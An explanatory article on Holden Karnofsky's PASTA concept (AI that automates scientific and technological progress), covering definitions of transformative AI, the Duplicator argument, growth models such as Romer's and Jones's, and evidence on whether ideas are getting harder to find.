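# AI that automates scientific and technological progress (PASTA)

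## Background: transformative AI and the scarcity of researchers

PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", is AI that could do the human work of advancing science and technology. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2021 while trying to forecast the year by which someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he wrote that this year was probably the number he would most value a good estimate of, though he allowed that the answer might be "never".

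The question came out of grantmaking. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He has since joined Anthropic, an AI company his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* From about 2019, a team at Open Philanthropy examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early summary of the hypotheses he and his Open Philanthropy colleagues were investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

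Karnofsky condensed much of that research for general readers on his blog, Cold Takes. In the resulting series, *The Most Important Century*, he argued that the 21st century could matter more for humanity than any other. He argued that advanced AI could set off explosive growth in science and the economy, leading within decades to a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. He thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. He also wrote that no expert consensus supported or contradicted him, because no field of experts studies the matter. In 2021, he put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

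### Two definitions of transformative AI

The term is older than the series. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He picked those two events because he considered them the most significant developments in history, ones that permanently altered the nature of civilisation. New technologies and ideas, the products of human intelligence, seemed to him to have largely driven both. Since the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, under which any of the following would count:

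- AI systems that could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

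PASTA grew out of the first of these. "Unaided" describes what the systems could do, and Karnofsky expected that people might still work alongside them and speed up the research.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a more measurable definition in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster. She based the factor of ten on the Industrial Revolution. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she put growth at roughly 0.1% a year before it and roughly 1% after. The economy now grows at 2 to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean 20 to 30%. Her definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable. A government or company might instead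 reserve such a system for military advantage, in which case the capability would exist but the growth would not appear in economic statistics.

Defining transformative AI by its effect leaves open what the program looks like or does, as Filan pointed out when interviewing Cotra in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Cotra agreed that the definition lacks concreteness, but it let her avoid arguments over whether the AI would be one program or many, or whether it could feel or love, none of which determines how much it would change the world. A second difficulty is that economic accelerations have many causes at once, as the Industrial Revolution did, and economists might argue for decades over how much of one to credit to software.

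### Growth rates and doubling times

Economic growth is the yearly change in the total quantity of goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. It can come from more people or from more output per person. Cold Takes' *What is Economic Growth?* points out that the official figures count only what people pay for, so they omit free entertainment and unpaid care at home.

Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound into large differences in output. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% growth, an economy that produces 100 units today produces 103 next year and 134 after ten years, and it reaches 200 after about 23 years. At 30%, it produces 130 next year, reaches 200 after about 2.6 years, and produces about 1,379 after ten years. In her conversation with Filan, Cotra described the same contrast as an economy that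 doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Nothing in current data resembles the growth that transformative AI would bring. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, and credits much of a slight upgrade to investment in AI infrastructure (Khaleej Times, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). That investment raises growth through building data centres and making chips. Transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, would have to raise growth by something like 20 percentage points or more through what the systems do once they are running.

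### The Duplicator

Karnofsky's argument that such rates are possible starts from the supply of people who have ideas. In *The Duplicator*, he first makes the argument without AI, using a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that copies whoever steps inside. The copy is an adult with the original's skills and memories, whereas a clone would start as a baby and need decades of raising and schooling. People can make as many copies as they like, but each has a noticeable cost.

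A machine that could copy people would immediately relieve the shortage of people nobody else can replace. A good part of the modern economy consists of working around their crowded schedules. Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for co-inventing the gene-editing method CRISPR, has more ideas than she has time to test. Copies of her could test them, and other copies could work on physics or computer science.

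The larger effect is on economic growth. In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (such as machines and energy) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. People both do the work and think of ways to do it better. Karnofsky argues that for most of history this created a feedback loop. New ideas raised output, more output fed more children, and a larger population had more ideas. Under plausible assumptions, such a loop makes the growth rate keep rising.

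The loop broke with the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates this transition to around 1880. Extra output then raised living standards instead of increasing the population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The Duplicator would restore the loop, because an economy could turn output directly into more researchers without waiting for children to grow up.

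In a toy example from Karnofsky, 100 people produce 100 units a year, making a copy of a person takes ten units, and the 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5%. The first year's output is enough to make ten copies. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units, which is enough for between eleven and twelve more. The population grows by 10% in the first year and 10.5% in the second, and the rate keeps rising because each person produces more while a copy still takes ten units. Karnofsky ran the example forward in a spreadsheet until the numbers grew too large for the software. A version in which the population simply grew exponentially ran for about 1,000 years without exceeding the software's limit.

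Karnofsky's example leaves out land, raw materials and experiments that take a fixed time to run. It also leaves out the possibility that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Karnofsky concedes that a growing population speeds up technology only if it grows faster than this difficulty does. The example does show why population is central to his argument. He thought a real economy could double every year or even every month, but whether it would depends on quantities that the example does not measure.

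### Why present growth must end

The second companion essay, Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*, is about the present rate of economic growth, which most people take as normal. Karnofsky assumes growth of 2% a year, a little below the current world figure, which doubles the economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and no one could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

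Some readers objected that human creativity could keep making life better without using ever more material. *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* discusses this objection at length. Karnofsky had written in the first essay that people might conceivably find a way to do this, but only through a transformation more radical than all the change in human history so far, so even then life could not carry on as usual.

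He therefore expects stagnation, in which growth fades out; explosion, in which growth speeds up until it reaches physical limits; or collapse, in which a catastrophe brings down civilisation. An explosion would be short by historical standards. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit set by the number of atoms within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20.

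The calculation is hard to fault, but it doesn't show that growth will change dramatically soon. Although farming-based civilisation is older than 8,200 years, as Karnofsky points out, that is still a long time, and growth could slow gradually over many centuries without any one of them standing out. His case for expecting something dramatic soon relies on the long-run record, in which growth has accelerated. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy observed that the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings must have taken millennia. When extended, the curve Roodman fitted to the historical data reaches infinity within this century. Karnofsky interprets that as the fastest growth that physical limits allow.

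Economists and forecasters dispute the shape of that curve. Cotra described two readings of the record to the Future of Life Institute. In the first, growth has accelerated more or less smoothly throughout history, and a further acceleration would continue the trend. In the second, humanity has changed its mode of growth once or twice, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and another such change would be a rare event. The last century or so fits the smooth reading badly. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that recent data show no acceleration and possibly a slowdown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* adds that an advanced economy already finds it extremely hard to sustain growth of about 3%, which should count against forecasts of much faster growth, though its author does expect AI to speed up science. The historical trend alone is therefore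 not enough to support a forecast of explosive growth this century. Such growth would need a new cause, and Karnofsky proposes a technology that multiplies the number of minds.

### Machine learning and compute

Unlike a human researcher, software can be copied, but whether it could do a researcher's job depends on how people build it. Karnofsky contrasts two chess programs to explain the main methods. For Deep Blue, programmers wrote out the rules for judging a position, such as nine points for capturing the opponent's queen. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. It is built around an artificial neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, which starts out choosing moves at random. After each game, training slightly strengthens some connections and weakens others, so that the network comes to associate positions like those in that game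 with a win for the side that won. After a very large number of games, it can tell which side is likely to win from almost any position, and so choose good moves.

Machine learning trains a system by trial and error instead of giving it step-by-step instructions. It suits tasks that people do without being able to explain how, such as telling a photograph of a dog from one of a cat. Much scientific work is like that too, although a research project often lacks the clear result of a chess game.

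All of this takes compute, the hardware and processing used to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments. The usual unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, a single simple calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Cotra cited an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> of these a second, with a wide margin of error. She treated compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress in her report, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to it. Training a system takes far more compute than running a copy of it. The trained network is a set of numbers that its owner can duplicate at will, and each duplicate needs only enough hardware to run on. Compute therefore plays the same role as the price of a copy in the Duplicator example. If AI could do research, the number of researchers would depend on the supply of chips and electricity.

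### Doing without "artificial general intelligence"

Debates about advanced AI usually focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Karnofsky had already proposed a less demanding standard, transformative AI, in 2016. An AI system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did while remaining poor at many other things. This mattered for his forecasts because it meant developers could reach transformative AI in many ways, some of which would not require reproducing most of what a brain does.

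By 2021, Karnofsky wanted to avoid what he called the "unnecessary baggage" of the AGI debate. The term "transformative AI" avoided that baggage but described only an outcome. PASTA names a kind of work, so observers can assess how much of it a given system does, years before economic growth figures change. Cotra's wording later shifted in the same direction. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes AI that brings a new future "via an explosion in science and technology R&D".

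The new term may lower the bar less than it first appears to. Karnofsky thought AI systems might meet it by acquiring generic human abilities, such as learning from a textbook or brainstorming solutions to a problem. An AI that could do everything scientists and engineers do might have few gaps left in its abilities.

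## What counts as automating science, and what does not

Karnofsky defined PASTA as AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. He meant either a single system or a collection of systems that could do this jointly. Much of the disagreement about PASTA comes from how people read this definition.

### The definition, clause by clause

The word "can" in the definition means that systems qualify as PASTA based on their abilities. A company that built such systems but never released them would still have built PASTA, even though science elsewhere would continue as before.

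"Automate" means that AI does an activity in place of people, whereas an ordinary research tool helps people do it. "Essentially" allows for some leftover human work, though Karnofsky gives no percentage. His explanation of why the computers of 2021 did not qualify is the best guide to how much he would allow. They played a part in innovation, but the supply of people still limited its pace. On this reading, AI could qualify even if a person had to sign a form once a month, but not if every project had to wait for a person's judgement. The share of working hours left to people is therefore a poor measure, because even 1% of the work could hold up the other 99%.

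PASTA has to cover "all of the human activities", which include reviewing, managing and engineering as well as having ideas. Karnofsky imagined training an AI on a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers, taking notes, writing instructions for new experiments and designing manufacturing processes, and a panel of human judges would rate how much each AI player was speeding up progress. He thought this wildly impractical and expected developers to train different AIs for different roles instead, with some writing papers, some criticising blueprints and "manager" AIs assigning the work. Other AIs would act as judges. One could learn to recognise original papers from how often later papers cite them, and its verdicts could then be used to train another AI to recognise them from only the paper and the earlier literature.

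It is less clear whether manual work also counts. Every move in the imaginary game takes place on a computer, and someone else would have to carry out the experiments. But Karnofsky also describes the end point as systems that can do everything in science and technology that used to require a human, which would include handling test tubes.

The definition covers only activities *needed* for progress. Universities put a great deal of effort into training new researchers, but progress would no longer depend on that if AI could fill the posts. The definition also covers only *human* activities, which excludes waiting for a cell culture to grow or for a probe to reach Jupiter. AI could therefore take over all the human work of science while many results still took as long to arrive as they do now.

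Karnofsky's definition uses the phrase "to speed up" but doesn't set a threshold, either for science or for the economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets one for the economy, requiring gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak keeps recoveries from counting. If a war cut output from 100 units to 60 and it climbed back to 80 the next year, output would have grown 33%, but the year would not qualify because output would have to exceed 130.

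The definition of PASTA also doesn't mention cost. AI systems that could do all of a laboratory's work at ten times the price of its staff would meet it, but hardly anyone would run them in large numbers. The Duplicator argument works only if copies are cheap relative to what they produce, so anyone who argues from PASTA to rapid growth also has to defend the assumption that the systems would be cheap.

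PASTA can be a collection of systems. Karnofsky expected it to come from many kinds of AI rather than one deliberate project. Each kind would have its own source of revenue and take on broader and broader tasks, until some set of them could do everything PASTA requires. In that case, it could arrive without an announcement, and testing any one product would not reveal it. An observer would have to check what all the available systems can do together and whether people still have to connect them.

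### Neighbouring concepts

PASTA overlaps with older, more familiar terms, and the most troublesome is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2026 essay that the term has become almost useless. In the early 2000s, people used it to contrast with narrow AI, such as programs that filtered spam or recognised postcodes, and AGI was so distant that nobody needed a precise definition. Current systems meet some definitions but fall well short of others. Toner points out that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade away.

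The definitions of AGI that Toner collected differ in how much scientific ability they require. One from OpenAI describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Research is a small part of all paid work, so a system could meet that definition and still do research poorly. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his work on measuring intelligence, defines AGI by how efficiently a system picks up skills outside its training data. A system might do this very efficiently without having learned any chemistry yet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, which would cover everything in research except the manual work.

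The forecasting site Metaculus uses a much more concrete definition in its question about the first general AI system. It requires one unified program that can pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, answer expert questions in many fields and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. A program could do all this without ever making a discovery. The rules also exclude separate subsystems combined to pass the tests, so a collection of systems that did all the world's research could still fail.

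High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers, is a stricter standard than PASTA or most versions of AGI because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence, which Toner describes as AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways, requires even greater intellectual ability.

Comprehensive AI services, an idea of the engineer Eric Drexler, is closest in spirit to Karnofsky's "collection of systems". It describes a growing range of separate AI services, including some that help develop new ones, rather than one all-purpose agent. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) cites Drexler for the possibility that such systems could improve through repeated rounds of research with people still in the loop, until together they could replace most current jobs.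 This would count as PASTA if people stayed in the loop because they wanted to supervise, but not if research would stall without them.

The table compares only the definitions of the concepts. It does not cover predictions that one kind of AI might lead to another, for example that automated AI research might soon produce PASTA.

| Concept | Meaning | Would it have to be PASTA? | Would PASTA have to be it? |
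|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | AI that does one kind of task and leaves the rest of the work to people | No, though a large enough collection could be | No, because PASTA could be one general system |
| Artificial general intelligence | Varies, from "most economically valuable work" to every human cognitive ability | Only on the broadest definitions, and then perhaps without the manual work | No, because it could lack abilities that research does not need |
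| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | No, because PASTA could leave nursing or plumbing to people |
| Superintelligence | AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways | Nearly always for the intellectual work, while the manual work would also need robots | No, because matching human researchers is enough |
| AI research automation | AI that does the work of AI research and development | No, because this is one field among many | Yes, because AI is one of the technologies PASTA would advance |
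| Comprehensive AI services | Separate AI services that together cover the full range of tasks | Yes, if research needs no human help | No, because PASTA could be a single agent, or do only science |
| Transformative AI | AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | No, because AI weapons or surveillance might bring such a change | No, because the speed-up might be too small |

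Toner recommends that anyone who expects a sudden change should name the specific milestone that would trigger it and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need humans for energy, chips or anything else. Self-sufficient AI goes further than PASTA, which could do all the world's research while people still built the power stations. PASTA mostly fits her advice, since it names a kind of work and comes with an argument for why automating that work would matter. But it is also open to the problem she describes with AGI, which she attributes to the jaggedness of current AI. Jagged systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. As AI takes over some parts of research long before others, people will disagree about whether it can do "essentially all" of the work yet.

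### Borderline cases

A program such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is clearly not PASTA. It speeds up biology by replacing a slow and expensive laboratory step, but people still decide which proteins to study, work out what a shape implies and turn the answer into a drug. Microscopes and search engines also sped up science, so speeding it up is not enough to count as PASTA.

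A system that proves theorems but cannot choose problems is harder to classify. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so proving takes up much of the human work in the field. Someone still has to decide which statements are worth proving and invent the concepts needed to state them. If one mathematician could keep thousands of copies of the system busy with good questions, the human share would be tiny, and the system might count as doing "essentially" all of the work. If good questions are scarce, more proving power would mostly produce theorems nobody wanted, and people would still limit the pace of progress. Even in the first case, the system would have automated only mathematics.

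Suppose a system designs experiments in every field and interprets the results, but relies on people to run them. This might be enough by the standard of the imaginary game, but it seems to fall short if the system must do everything that formerly required a human. For Karnofsky's argument, the important question is whether the human part limits the pace. If the system designs 1,000 experiments a day for a laboratory that can run ten, knowledge will advance at the speed of ten experiments a day, though they may be better chosen. Society could train technicians faster than it could train scientists like Jennifer Doudna, so the limit would loosen somewhat, but it would remain because the number of technicians still depends on the number of people. On balance such a system falls short, although it comes closer than the theorem prover and might still change the world a great deal.

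Many narrow tools can meet the definition if together they cover every step, even if none of them can hold a conversation or do anything outside its speciality. Those steps include deciding what to try next. Suppose that one tool reads the literature, another proposes molecules, a robot makes them and another program analyses the data, but a scientist chooses what to try after each round. These tools don't meet the definition, because each new round has to wait for the scientist's decision. Karnofsky fills this role with manager AIs, which oversee and allocate the work of the others.

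A system that automates only AI research is not PASTA either, since it does no medicine, materials science or engineering outside AI. It is the most important partial case because it produces better AI, which might then learn to do the rest. Some sceptics doubt that such a system could exist. They think automating AI research is as hard as building AGI, so a system that could do it could do most other research too. But most AI experiments run on computers, which makes AI research easier to automate than much of science. A system could therefore lead AI research without being able to run a laboratory that works with chemicals and living cells, so it seems safer to treat automating AI research and PASTA as separate milestones.

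### A scientist or an automation of science?

A more philosophical objection concerns the word "automate". One sceptic argued in an online discussion that it suggests a mindless process that reliably turns out a product, whereas science is creative and open-ended. On this view, science requires forming beliefs about the world, revising them in the light of evidence and sometimes abandoning a whole framework. If a digital copy of a human researcher made discoveries, the sceptic would say that someone had created a being that can do science, not that anyone had automated science. Such a being would still have to gather data, design experiments and wait for physical results.

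The objector also drew on the philosophers Karl Popper and David Deutsch, who hold that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. The objector added the premise that automating something requires being able to predict it, and concluded that automating science is in some sense impossible.

When another participant asked for clarification, the sceptic accepted that an artificial general intelligence could do science but said that this would not count as automation. For PASTA, then, the dispute is largely about the word "automation". Karnofsky's definition concerns human activities, and his argument requires only that something other than a human can do them and that its owners can make more of it quickly. A digital scientist would meet both conditions. Karnofsky compared PASTA's effects with those of "digital people",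 so he clearly did not have a mindless process in mind.

The premise about prediction is also doubtful. Nobody at DeepMind could have predicted AlphaZero's moves, and Karnofsky notes that its designers did not need much of a vision of how it would think. They built a process that finds good moves. A process that finds good theories would be far harder to build, but not because its designers could not predict the theories.

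The objection is still right on two points. Physical results take time, whether a person or an AI is waiting for them. Calling the technology a "process" could also lead people to picture a machine with no aims, when a system able to do all of a scientist's work might have goals its makers did not intend.

### How large a speed-up?

The most thorough criticism of the definitions came from a reader who commented when Karnofsky posted his series online for discussion. The reader pointed out that the wording of PASTA could mean a marginal speed-up or one of several orders of magnitude, although parts of the series seem to assume the larger one.

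The reader thought it quite likely that every human activity in science would be automated gradually, at familiar rates of growth, rather than with a rapid speed-up. Computers and other machines already do most of the calculation, illustration, simulation and manufacturing that science depends on. A scientist from an earlier century might say that the vast majority of science is automated today, yet growth has not exploded. Going from 90% to 99% automation could likewise take years of fairly steady growth. Even if fully automated science is inevitable in the long run, it does not follow that a growth explosion is inevitable or even likely.

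The reader made a similar complaint about transformative AI. The world economy grew almost threefold between about 1760 and 1840, a common dating of the Industrial Revolution, and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Those are average rates of about 1.4% and 4.3% a year. Software was essential to the later growth, so one could argue that it has already helped bring about a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. Definitions based on growth rates also leave out slow transformations. An economy growing at only 1% a year would be about four and a half times its present size after 150 years, and by then AI could have changed who holds power and what values prevail.

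Karnofsky replied in the same discussion, agreeing that "transformative AI" is quite vague and that he could not simply hand the question to professional forecasters. He kept the term because he thought it referred to something important and had not seen a better way to describe it. On PASTA, he said that some degree of automation would make science advance dramatically faster than it ever has, though he considered this neither self-evident nor tightly proven by the series. His reasons were the feedback loop between ideas and researchers, the projection of past growth without the limit on population, and the potential of particular technologies that might result. The reader was not satisfied and asked why a concept too vague for a clearly resolvable forecast should be suitable for estimating the year transformative AI arrives.

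The critic is right about the wording, and Karnofsky more or less conceded the point. But the gap is less damaging than it looks if PASTA names an ability and explosive growth is a separate prediction about what follows from it. If the definition included a tenfold speed-up, PASTA would cause explosive growth by definition, and nobody could test whether it does. It is better to ask first whether AI can do all the work, and then whether growth passes a threshold such as the 130% in *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

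The argument about gradual automation is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's case, because it concerns what would happen. He has to answer that when machines took over calculation in the past, scientists moved on to work that machines could not do, and the number of scientists continued to limit progress. Steady growth under those conditions is weak evidence about what happens when machines can do all of the work. It is still some evidence, since machines might take over the last human tasks one at a time over decades, with each step raising growth only a little.

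### Degrees of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to make "transformative" less vague by dividing it into levels. In their account, all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time).

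- **Narrowly transformative AI** could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous drones are their examples, and they thought that existing technology might already be enough.
- **Transformative AI** could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. A general rise in economic productivity would be one sign of it.
- **Radically transformative AI** could do the same and also sharply alter the measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

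Their top level corresponds to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI, so an author who says only "transformative" could mean a change like electricity or a change like the start of farming. The levels also provide a possible reply to the comparison with the computer age. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class computers and the internet with electricity and steam power as general-purpose technologies, which spread to many uses across the economy. They set the Industrial Revolution apart because it began the sustained growth that has continued since. On that view, growth after 1940 was faster but continued an existing pattern. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about where one pattern ends and another begins, and the critic's figures show that the size of the growth alone is not enough to decide this.

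The levels classify AI by its effects, but PASTA is defined by an ability, so AI could reach the top level without being PASTA. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that automating "substantive parts of the scientific process" might speed up science on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. If so, the system that designs experiments for people to run could be radically transformative without meeting Karnofsky's definition. Conversely, AI that could do all research might have effects closer to those of electricity if it cost too much to run widely or if each result took years to test physically.

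They also asked whether the lower levels would come first and serve as a warning. Historical examples don't settle this. The domestication of plants and the steam engine each began as a single critical technology and led to radical change, while nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead directly to broader change. They thought radically transformative AI could arrive without smaller transformations before it, in which case governments would have to prepare without having seen a milder version. The gradual automation that Karnofsky's critic expected would give governments far more time to adjust.

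## The argument from automated research to explosive growth

Karnofsky's case that PASTA would bring explosive growth comes down to five premises:

- Lasting economic growth comes from new ideas.
- The supply of minds limits the supply of ideas.
- PASTA would let its owners copy research minds.
- Ideas do not get harder to find so quickly that the difficulty cancels out the extra minds.
- Nothing else limits progress.

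Karnofsky admits on Cold Takes that he could have done more to defend the last premise, which depends on how complete the automation has to be. The other premises belong to growth economics, and economists worked out most of that theory without AI in mind.

### Ideas, minds and copies

Machines alone cannot keep an economy growing. If a workshop buys its ten carpenters a second set of tools, output rises a little, and a third set adds almost nothing. Ideas avoid this limit because any number of people can use the same one at once. A better recipe for steel is as useful to a thousand mills as to one. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether the world economy could grow ten times faster this century. In the full study for Coefficient Giving, he looked at the models economists use to project growth to 2100. In these models, output per person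 grows in the long run only as fast as technology does.

In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the researchers would permanently double the growth rate. But Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that US growth has averaged about 2% a year for 200 years, even though spending on research has risen substantially.

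More research effort seems to produce more ideas, but not proportionally more. Fort and colleagues linked US census records of firms to patents from 1977 onwards and measured how a firm's patenting changed with its research spending. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it was associated with about 4.8% more. At that rate, a firm that doubled its spending would get roughly 40% more patents. These estimates are not causal, since a firm might raise its research budget because it already has promising ideas. They also miss the many ideas that are never patented.

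Population growth will probably slow this century, and the number of researchers will then grow more slowly too. If progress depends on the number of minds, it will probably slow as well without AI. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible in that case, based on much the same theory that makes explosive growth plausible if AI can do research.

The number of AI systems doing research would equal the available compute divided by the compute each one needs, so if engineers halved that need, the same chips could run twice as many. However, copies of one system would share its blind spots and might well have the same ideas at the same time. The value of copying would therefore depend partly on how well the owners could get the copies to work on different things.

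### The Jones model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, proposed an alternative to Romer's model in 1995. In its usual form, it has one equation for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is research effort and δ is a constant that converts effort into progress. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers helps. It is usually below 1 because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the research effort makes technology grow 68% faster, since 2<sup>0.75</sup> is about 1.68. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, every doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

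If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology can grow steadily too, but only if the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. This happens when technology grows λ/β times as fast as effort. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort. Under steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so *r* is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

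For human researchers, the growth of *L* comes from outside the model, mainly from population and education. For AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, it can come from the technology itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of compute and *A* is the efficiency with which AI systems use it. Putting this into the equation gives:

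growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on *A* is positive and growth speeds up as technology improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Progress therefore accelerates exactly when *r* is above 1. Each doubling of technology doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but it also makes the remaining problems harder, which divides the speed by 2<sup>β</sup>. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but his threshold is the same.)

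Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>β − λ</sup> times as long as the one before. If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the last, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes about 10. With the same λ and *r* = 0.7, β is about 1.07 and each doubling takes about 1.25 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 15 months.

| Doubling of technology | Months if *r* = 1.5 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.7 |
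|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.1 | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 8.5 | 12 | 18.7 |
| Fifth | 6 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Tenth | 2.5 | 12 | 89 |
| All ten together | 62 | 120 | 398 |

Ten doublings improve technology about a thousandfold. They take just over five years if *r* is 1.5 and 33 years if it is 0.7. Even in the slower case, the early doublings are fast by ordinary standards. Progress on fixed hardware can't sustain its own acceleration when *r* is below 1, but there can still be a large burst of it.

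If the doublings in the first column continued forever, infinitely many would occur within about six years and four months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He treats the equation as describing part of the growth, much as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic.

Ord's main criticism is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when in practice people or machines have to design a better system, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of this loop the generation time, and proves that technology can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose every generation is twice as good as the last but takes at least three months, however many researchers work on it. Progress in the first column would then reach its top speed at the ninth doubling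 and continue at four doublings a year, which is still very fast but is steady exponential growth.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence on whether *r* is above or below 1 seems to count against the argument. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across many industries. Its clearest case was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

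The working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates research productivity for the whole US economy. It divides research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate research effort, the number of researchers the money could hire, and then divides the growth rate of productivity by that number. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the US has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

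Research productivity can fall even when *r* is 1 or higher. The value of *r* depends on how much technology improved in return for the extra research effort, which β measures. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, which makes *r* equal to 1/β.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Moore's Law, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
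| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Sales of listed US firms, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

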